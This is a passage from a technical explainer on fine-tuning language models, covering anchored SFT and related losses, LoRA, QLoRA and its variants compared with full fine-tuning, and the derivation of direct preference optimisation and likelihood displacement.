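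Wang and colleagues' tests are less favourable. Anchored SFT beat DFT in all nine combinations of model and dataset but beat ordinary SFT in only four. DFT scored below SFT in all nine, even on single attempts at MATH-500 after maths training. They sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 1.0, so DFT's lower scores fit the suspicion that its earlier lead came partly from sharpening.

Anchored SFT is also the most expensive of these losses, because a frozen copy of the base model has to process every training example alongside the model in training. Wang and colleagues recorded the GPU-hours needed to tune an adapter for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 30,000 examples:

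| Loss | One-time preparation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 120.0 |
| GEM | – | 118.2 |
| LP-SFT | 25.0 | 120.2 |
| Anchored SFT | – | 238.4 |

LP-SFT avoids the second model by storing the base model's top ten logits in advance, and later runs on the same data can reuse them.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using anchored SFT on GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, despite the extra computing resources the method needs. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 and is estimated from the demonstrated token alone, as r − 1 − log r, where r is the token's base probability divided by its current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate in either direction. It limits how far the demonstrated token's probability can move but does not measure how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, so it protects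 alternatives less directly than the full penalty.

A fixed anchor can also hold back learning that a developer wants. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes a moving anchor. In each round, the method sets a target partway between the current model and one that has already had SFT, then trains the current model to match that target.

### When a model trains on its own successes

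A poor loss harms only one model when the dataset is fixed, but the damage can carry forward if the model also produces the next round's training data. Ng and Dodgson studied this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and a file-cleanup task. An attempt succeeds if it deletes at least 5% of the disposable files, leaves the protected ones alone and keeps the system usable. Each round trains a fresh adapter on the original model, using 500 fixed examples and successful attempts from up to three recent rounds. The new agent then attempts the task, and its successes become training data for later rounds.

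"Success can still fail" refers to the finding that most of the agents got worse even though every example of the task came from a verified success. The table gives average success on 200 fixed test items over three runs.

| Loss | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.2% | Stopped |
| SFT with KL | 3.0% | Stopped |
| DFT | 22.2% | 40.8% (two runs) |
| Anchored SFT | 61.5% | 92.3% |

The SFT runs, with and without the penalty, ended between rounds 6 and 8 because the agents no longer succeeded often enough to supply training data. One DFT run ended too.

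Ng and Dodgson trained new adapters on the data behind DFT's round-6 agents. Success was 54.2% with SFT and 66.8% with anchored SFT, compared with DFT's 22.2%, so the data were better than the DFT agents' success rate implied. Runs that switched from DFT to anchored SFT at round 3 reached 93.8% by round 10. The data still mattered, since anchored SFT reached only 29.3% when trained on data the SFT agents had collected.

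The result probably arises because weighting and anchoring reinforce each other. For a demonstrated token with probability 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the anchor's coefficient is a tenth of the imitation term's in SFT with KL, but ten times the imitation term's in anchored SFT. Odd tokens in a response that succeeded by luck are therefore unlikely to pull the model away from the base.

The anchor did not always keep behaviour varied. By round 9, one of the three anchored runs used the same code for all 200 test items and solved every one. Runs with so little variety can fail abruptly. One DFT run solved all 200 items at round 5 with only five different final scripts, then solved none at round 6.

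Ng and Dodgson used one model, one task and one training seed, and a second experiment ranked the methods differently. In that experiment, they trained the same model once on invented documents and measured its loss on the answers to questions about events it had not read about. SFT with KL had the lowest loss of the four methods, at 8.15. SFT and anchored SFT were both near 8.48, and DFT was at 19.44. Without this training, the model had a lower loss than with any of the four methods, at 7.82. Anchored SFT best preserved the model's answers to ordinary trivia questions.

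### Is the best SFT checkpoint the best place to start reinforcement learning?

The loss that gives the best model after SFT is often not the best preparation for reinforcement learning. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic puzzles with many different SFT losses, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning, which changed their ranking considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best loss after SFT was one that ignores every token below a probability threshold. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with that loss was the worst of all, including the one that started from ordinary SFT.

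Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two stages. SFT trains the model on another model's solutions, here Qwen3-8B's, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. For example, the other model may often follow step A with B and then C. If the model being trained would rarely continue that way, learning to write A leads it to a point where it cannot use what it was taught about the later steps.

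Their remedy, PEAR, weights each token by how plausible the rest of the solution is for the model in training. For token t of a T-token solution, the weight is

Gₜ = γ^(T−t) × the product of p(yⱼ)/b(yⱼ) over all later tokens j

where p is the probability under the model in training, b is the probability under the model that wrote the solution, and γ is at most 1. Limits on the ratios and the weights keep the product from exploding or vanishing. If the other model follows A with B and C with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the model in training would do so with probability 0.02, those two tokens cut A's weight to about 0.03.

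After reinforcement learning, PEAR raised single-attempt success on the puzzles from 13.1% to 38.3% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On the AIME 2025 maths contest, a small DeepSeek model's success within eight attempts rose from 5% to 35%, although that contest has only 30 problems. These are the largest gains reported. They show that PEAR can help, but they don't prove that the mismatch caused the reversals. Another possible cause is that ignoring unlikely tokens left the model with too few different approaches to try. However, success within many attempts after SFT, a measure of variety, did not reliably predict the final ranking.

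A more controlled experiment suggests that the kind of variety matters. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers, in which each problem was to find either the result of a series of steps or the unknown starting number. They taught one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to work forwards, one to work backwards, and one to use either method at random. All three scored about 80% after SFT. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the version that knew both methods learned which one suited each type of problem and reached at least 95%.

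All three versions used the same training loss, so the difference came entirely from the solutions in the data. Keeping some probability on "let" as well as "divide" may preserve another way to word a step, but reinforcement learning helped most here when the data included a second method of solving the problem.

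## How do adapters work, and do they match full fine-tuning?

Besides choosing a loss, a developer has to decide which weights training may change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, but it takes far more memory than running the model and produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. An adapter is a small set of added weights that training changes while the original weights stay frozen. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is by far the most common kind.

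### Extra layers and trainable prefixes

Before LoRA, an adapter usually meant a pair of small layers inserted into each block of the network. The first layer compresses the vector passing through the block into a much shorter one, and the second expands it back to its original length. This bottleneck keeps the number of new weights small.

The drawback is that adapters slow the model down, because the extra layers can't run until the layers before them finish. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed a medium-sized GPT-2 model on a single text of 128 tokens. It took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the adapter design. When the model processed 32 longer texts together, with smaller adapters, the delay was only 2 to 3%.

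Prefix tuning trains a set of vectors that the network processes like extra tokens in front of the prompt, without adding layers. These vectors take up part of the input length. Hu and colleagues also found the method hard to train, since adding more vectors sometimes made the results worse.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector x to give an output Wx. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted matrix is

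W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a constant that the developer chooses.

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16. Full fine-tuning trains all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. LoRA trains 16 × 4,096 weights in each of A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 1/128 as many. A reduces an input vector x from 4,096 numbers to 16, B expands those back to 4,096, and the program scales the result and adds it to Wx.

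LoRA can change every entry of W, but not independently. With a rank of 1, for example, B might be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (3, 0, 1). Their product has the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0), which are all multiples of A. At rank 16, every row of the change is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning needs only low-rank changes. Full fine-tuning often makes changes of much higher rank, though it may not need to.

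Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. Starting both at zero would not work. If G is the gradient of the loss for the whole matrix W′, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

gradient for B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If A and B were both zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever move. With only B at zero, the first update changes B, and A starts to learn once B has grown.

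The factor α/r keeps the early updates about the same size at any rank. BA is the sum of r products, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports early learning curves so close across ranks that the researchers worried a bug was keeping the rank setting from having any effect.

Researchers disagree about how to set α at high ranks. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) recommends making it twice the rank, because at rank 256 an α of 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate tested. Thinking Machines Lab used an α of 32 at every rank and could not find anything better.

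After training, a developer can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result in place of W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, so it avoids the delay that bottleneck adapters cause. Alternatively, the developer can keep the adapters separate, so that one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters, and apply different adapters to different customers' requests at the same time.

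### What LoRA saves

LoRA mainly saves memory. For each weight it trains, the usual optimiser needs three extra numbers, a gradient and two running averages. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is about 50 million extra numbers with full fine-tuning and 393,216 with LoRA at rank 16. On the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using a rank of 4 and adapting only two matrices per layer. Storing a hundred such tasks would take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

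LoRA also needs less arithmetic. For each matrix, full fine-tuning does three calculations of about equal size: multiplying the input by the matrix, passing the gradient back through the matrix to earlier layers, and computing the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller calculations for A and B, so Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

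LoRA does not reliably make training faster. Hu and colleagues processed about a third more tokens per second with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tends to be slower in standard programs at the same batch size. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports almost the same time per update for both.

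### QLoRA: storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

With LoRA, most of the remaining memory holds the frozen weights. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to store them in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, which cuts a model of 65 billion weights from 130 gigabytes to about 33. The matrices A and B stay in 16-bit precision because training has to make small changes to them. For each calculation, the program converts the frozen weights back to higher precision. Gradients pass through these weights, leaving them unchanged, to reach the adapters.

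Four bits can represent only 16 values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, so evenly spaced values would waste several of the 16 on large weights that rarely occur. QLoRA's format, 4-bit NormalFloat, spaces the values so that each one stands for about the same number of weights, which puts them closer together near zero.

The program also has to store scaling constants that restore the weights to their original range. QLoRA compresses these constants too, a step called double quantisation. According to *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026), this saves about 0.37 bits per weight, or roughly 3 gigabytes for the 65-billion-weight model. QLoRA can also use memory outside the graphics chip when memory use briefly peaks. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes how such techniques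 and 8-bit optimiser states make it possible to fine-tune a model with several billion weights on one commodity chip.

Biderman and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether QLoRA matches full fine-tuning. QLoRA's developers found that it did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when they trained LLaMA models on Alpaca and FLAN data. The Tülu 2 team trained on their own data mixture and found that QLoRA did worse on a broader set of tests.

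### DoRA and other variants

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA. One of the best known, DoRA, treats the size and direction of each column of a weight matrix separately. The column (3, 4), for instance, has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). DoRA uses LoRA's matrices to change the direction and trains the length as a separate number:

W′ = m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

Here ‖W + BA‖ is the list of column lengths, the division is column by column, and m holds the trained lengths. Training can then change a column's length without using the adapter's limited rank. Other variants keep LoRA's formula but start A and B from more informative values than random numbers and zeros. PiSSA uses the strongest components of W, and LoRA-GA uses the gradient of full fine-tuning's first step.

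The reported gains were often large. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, cite improvements of around 10% for PiSSA on school maths and 37.2% for DoRA on common-sense reasoning. They also reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate and only one had searched over learning rate, batch size and rank together.

The choice matters because the best learning rate differs between variants. In the largest comparison so far, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths at eight learning rates and tested it on the GSM8K school maths problems. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 and plain LoRA 52.82. With the best rate for each method, the top variant scored 75.59 and plain LoRA 75.51. Plain LoRA also matched or beat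 most variants on code, language classification and images.

He et al. attribute the early lead to the size of the first gradients, which are about 100 times larger with LoRA-GA than with plain LoRA. A variant with larger gradients makes good progress at a learning rate that is too low for LoRA, but raising LoRA's learning rate removes the advantage. DoRA also needed about 75% more memory than LoRA in their standard set-up, although a common memory-saving technique can reduce this.

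That study used a rank of 8 for most methods and only one random seed, so it cannot rule out small differences. Lee and colleagues tested nine variants on four models, at several ranks, and reached the same conclusion. With tuned learning rates, all the methods came within 1 to 2% of each other. On the smallest model, where they averaged three runs per setting, the best and worst methods differed by 0.84 percentage points. The choice of variant therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of learning rate.

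### Why do comparisons with full fine-tuning disagree?

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. With RoBERTa, a language model of 125 million weights, LoRA averaged 87.2 on eight language-understanding tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, a LoRA rank of 1 or 2 was enough. But Biderman and colleagues point out that these tasks are easy for modern models.

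On harder material, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA at the usual ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab later found no difference between the two on typical post-training data. O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved nearly all of the same improvement. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how much data the studies used, which layers they adapted, how they set the learning rate, and whether they measured loss or success at a task.

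### How much the adapter has to learn

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths. For each subject, they trained it once on instruction data and once on a much larger amount of ordinary text from that subject. The table gives the highest scores they report, as percentages of problems solved.

| Training data | Tokens in the dataset | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
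| Code instructions | 73 million | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths instructions | 103 million | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Code text | 20 billion | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Maths text | 14.7 billion | 20.3 | 29.3 |

A large adapter could match full fine-tuning when trained on instruction data, but not when trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text, where the gap widened as training went on. Full fine-tuning reached about the same level after 4 billion tokens as LoRA did after 16 or 20 billion.

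Smaller adapters did worse on code instructions. After four passes through the data, the model solved 35.8% of the problems with a rank-16 adapter and 41.7% with a rank-64 adapter. On maths, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning, at 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because English word problems are closer than code to what the base model had already seen. They also trained on the Tülu 2 mixture of general instructions, where even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning on conversation, school maths and MMLU.

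To find a general rule, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on general instructions and reasoning traces, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every case. High-rank adapters learned at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank ones kept up for a while and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

They interpret this as an adapter running out of capacity, and a rough calculation shows how that could happen. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. Text typically has a loss of around 1 bit per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 700 million weights, enough to store 1.4 billion bits. Llama-2-7B is similar in size, so the 20 billion tokens of code text were far too much for its adapters,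 while the 73 million tokens of code instructions should have fitted easily.

By the same calculation, a rank-64 adapter could hold nearly five times the information in the code instructions, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning. Capacity therefore explains the results on ordinary text better than those on code instructions. The figure of 2 bits per weight is a limit for very long training. Thinking Machines Lab says it cannot yet predict accurately when an adapter will fall behind.

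The calculation works well for reinforcement learning, in which each attempt may provide only about one bit of information, whether it succeeded or failed. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter with about 3 million weights did as well as full fine-tuning.

O'Neill and colleagues used small customer datasets, with 5,000 examples and between 0.65 and 15 million response tokens. On two of them, raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.010 per token, and raising it further to 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001. A developer with a few thousand examples therefore has little reason to use the rank of 256 that Biderman and colleagues recommend for code.

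### Which layers to adapt

These models are transformers, networks with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, and feedforward layers process each token's vector separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, to keep the method simple and train fewer weights, and many later projects did the same.

Adapting the feedforward layers matters more than adapting attention. Biderman and colleagues found that adapting attention alone gave lower scores on code than adapting the feedforward layers alone, and that the feedforward layers provided most of the gain from adapting everything. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the number of trainable weights could not explain this. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on attention did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feedforward layers, though both had about 250 million weights. Adapting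 attention as well as the feedforward layers gave no further improvement.

One possible reason is that early in fine-tuning, the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how the model's predictions change. In these models, those are the feedforward layers. An adapter that leaves them out cannot closely imitate full fine-tuning, even when there is very little data.

### Learning rate and batch size

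Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab both found that LoRA works best with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The lab estimated the ratio at 9.8, using 14 Llama and Qwen models, and its researchers have no adequate explanation for it. According to a simple theoretical argument, the ratio should be the model's vector length divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a length of 4,096 and an α of 32. But the measured ratio did not depend on the model in this way.

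O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The best rate for LoRA was 0.001 on models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and the best for full fine-tuning was around 0.00003. They tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, so their result is only one step away from a ratio of ten.

O'Neill and colleagues also lowered the learning rate gradually during each run, whereas Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant. When they retrained some adapters at a constant rate, 0.001 gave a clearly higher loss than before, while 0.0003 did about as well with either schedule. The best rate therefore seems to be lower when it is held constant, which would bring the ratio closer to ten. Their runs were also short, and Thinking Machines Lab suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs of under 100 updates, because B needs time to grow from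 zero.

A poorly chosen learning rate can decide a comparison by itself. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a matched pair of small models, with 400 million weights each, to judge whether a user's prompt was safe. One was a decoder, which predicts text from left to right like the other models here, and the other was an encoder, which reads the whole text at once. They first used a conventional learning rate for each method, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. At these rates, full fine-tuning scored two to three points higher than LoRA on both models when the training target was the label alone.

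They then searched for the best learning rate for each method on the encoder, using examples kept out of the final test. Both best rates were a quarter of the original ones, so the original rates had the right tenfold ratio but were both too high. This had harmed LoRA much more than full fine-tuning. Over 15 runs of each method at the new rates, LoRA averaged 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the two-point margin the team had set in advance for calling them equivalent. LoRA's results also varied much less from run to run than before.

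In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not help. The lab suspects that the product of two matrices, BA, is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the problem may not matter much in practice, except to developers who want large batches for speed.

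Thinking Machines Lab concludes that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on most post-training data, given a suitable learning rate, a moderate batch size and adapters on all layers. Hugging Face's guide, named *LoRA Without Regret* after the lab's article, explains how to reproduce the results with Hugging Face's open training library.

### A small gap in loss and no clear gap in task scores

O'Neill and colleagues ran their 72 comparisons on nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with four datasets and two batch sizes. They applied LoRA at rank 64 to all layers and chose the best learning rate separately for each method. To compare datasets, they measured how much of full fine-tuning's improvement LoRA recovered. For example, if full fine-tuning lowered the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 and LoRA lowered it to 0.51, LoRA would have recovered 98%. The median in the study was also 98%, and the figures for individual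 models ranged from 97% to 99%. LoRA trained 3.1% to 12.6% as many weights as full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning's lead is tiny but consistent enough to be real, although the 72 comparisons are not independent because they share models and data. The average gap was 0.008 per token on the smallest Qwen model and 0.003 on the largest. A gap of 0.008 means that the probability LoRA gave the demonstrated tokens was, on geometric average, about 0.8% lower in relative terms. Thinking Machines Lab could easily have described curves that close as the same.

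O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether a model's loss predicts its score on the task, using a grader they had developed with each customer. When they changed only the learning rate and batch size, models with a lower loss usually scored higher. But they calculated this separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so it does not show that a slightly lower loss makes full fine-tuning better at the task.

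Their experiment on epochs suggests that it does not. They trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four and eight epochs, using both methods. The loss on held-out examples was lowest by about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. But task scores held steady or improved up to eight epochs, much as human ratings of InstructGPT had kept improving after its loss got worse. At the same number of epochs, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the task score. It was clearly ahead on a dataset about property leasing, while the difference on one about customer support was within the noise.

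Extra epochs made the models worse at following precise instructions, which neither the loss nor the task score measured. Qwen3-8B's score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell from 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support data to 0.34 after eight. LoRA models' scores fell by similar amounts. For the same amount of training, using 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. O'Neill and colleagues therefore recommend adding data and stopping after about two epochs.

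All three authors work for Baseten, a company that serves models for customers, and the data come from its customers' tasks. Baseten produced the training examples with its own method, in which a model revises each answer until it passes the customer's grader. Such clean and consistent examples may be easier for an adapter to learn than ordinary data. The task scores come from the same graders, so they show how well the models learned what the graders reward, and other tests of quality might give a different result.

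### Changing what the model learns to write

Alderete and colleagues closed the gap another way. They trained their decoder to give a one-word verdict on each prompt, then trained it again to follow the verdict with a sentence explaining the reason. The table shows average accuracy on the safety test, with safe and unsafe prompts weighted equally.

| Training target | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
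|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label only | Conventional | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Encoder, label only | Tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Decoder, one-word verdict | Conventional | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Conventional | 82.7 | 82.6 |

Adding a reason after the verdict in each training example raised LoRA's accuracy by 4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 1.3, though the smaller gain could be chance. The reason cannot have affected the verdict at test time, because the model generates the verdict first. It must have helped during training, when each example gave the model about 37 tokens to learn from instead of two. The extra tokens alone were not enough, since a sentence of the same length with no useful content brought no improvement.

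This result complicates the idea that LoRA falls behind when there is too much to learn. The researchers had predicted that longer answers would be harder for a small adapter and widen the gap, but it narrowed. However, they did not tune the decoder's learning rates. Tuning alone closed the gap on the encoder, so it might also have closed the gap on the decoder without adding reasons to the answers.

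### Learning less and forgetting less

LoRA may cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on code instructions, the model averaged 50.9% on these tests with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% with full fine-tuning, but it also learned less about code with the adapter. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. On maths, it forgot nearly as much, and full fine-tuning gave a slightly better compromise between learning and forgetting.

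Part of the difference may again come from the learning rate. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) points out that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the rate that was best for learning. With full fine-tuning, lowering the rate also makes a model learn less and forget less. In the 2026 paper's tests on GPT-2, which covered a range of rates and used the same optimiser as in pretraining, full fine-tuning generally gave a better compromise between learning and forgetting than LoRA. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well.

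## How does direct preference optimisation differ from imitation?

SFT only gives a model responses to copy, which can't show that one answer is better than another or that a plausible answer is wrong. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it shouldn't state it as fact in half its answers on the subject. A preference pair adds this information by marking one response as chosen and another as rejected.

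In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each school maths training problem and paired correct solutions with wrong ones. Imitating only the correct solutions through SFT also made the wrong ones more likely, and left the two close in probability. The correct and wrong solutions probably shared much of their wording and layout, and the SFT loss has no term that penalises the wrong ones.

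### From comparisons to a loss

The established way to learn from comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. After SFT, the model writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. A reward model is trained on these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the SFT model. Training requires several networks and a lot of sampling, and it is often unstable.

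Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and removes both the reward model and the sampling. For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward of response y, π the policy in training and π₀ the reference model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where the sum covers all possible responses and β sets the price of moving away from π₀. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two terms gives

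−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z. Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one response's odds against another by e, or about 2.7, when β = 0.1, but by only about 1.1 when β = 1.

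Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

exp(r(y⁺)) / (exp(r(y⁺)) + exp(r(y⁻))) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Only the difference in rewards matters, and both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* and taking the negative log-likelihood of the human choices gives the DPO loss:

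L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward. They prove that it can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

In the DPO paper's summarisation experiment, DPO clearly did better than further imitation. The starting model had 6 billion parameters and had already undergone SFT on summaries of forum posts. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not improve it significantly. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

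### The gradient and the role of β

For one pair, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) × [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The term ∇log π(y⁺) is exactly the SFT update on the chosen response. DPO subtracts the corresponding update for the rejected response and multiplies the difference by a weight, the σ term, which depends on how well the policy already separates the pair.

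The weight on each preference pair in DPO's gradient is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model are the same. It approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and 0 if it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate. SFT keeps raising the probability of the demonstrated tokens until it is near 1, whereas DPO's updates shrink once the preferred response is far enough ahead of the rejected one, however unlikely both are.

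β determines how far apart is enough. Suppose the chosen response's log ratio, log(π(y)/π₀(y)), is 10 higher than the rejected one's. The weight is then 0.27 with β = 0.1 but only 0.007 with β = 0.5, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A larger β slows the separation without setting a firm limit, because the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap widens.

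### One loss, two opposite outcomes

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If β = 0.1 and the log ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the difference is 5 and the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 5) ≈ 0.474. Log ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss because they also differ by 5.

| | Log ratios (chosen, rejected) | Loss | Chosen response compared with the start | Rejected response compared with the start |
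|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0, 0 | 0.693 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Outcome A | +2, −3 | 0.474 | 7.4 times as likely | 1/20 as likely |
| Outcome B | −2, −7 | 0.474 | 1/7.4 as likely | About 1/1,100 as likely |

In outcome B, training has made the preferred response much less likely, and the probability it lost has gone to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses both fall. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

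### Where the probability went

Several teams had already seen chosen responses become less likely, and had blamed long responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these was necessary, because the same thing happened when they trained on one prompt at a time with one-token responses. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens that became more likely.

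| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Gained, same meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" | – |
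| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The probability moved harmlessly to other spellings of the preferred answer when the two responses had opposite meanings, but much of it could move to the opposite answer when they had similar meanings.

The same thing happened in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on new requests.

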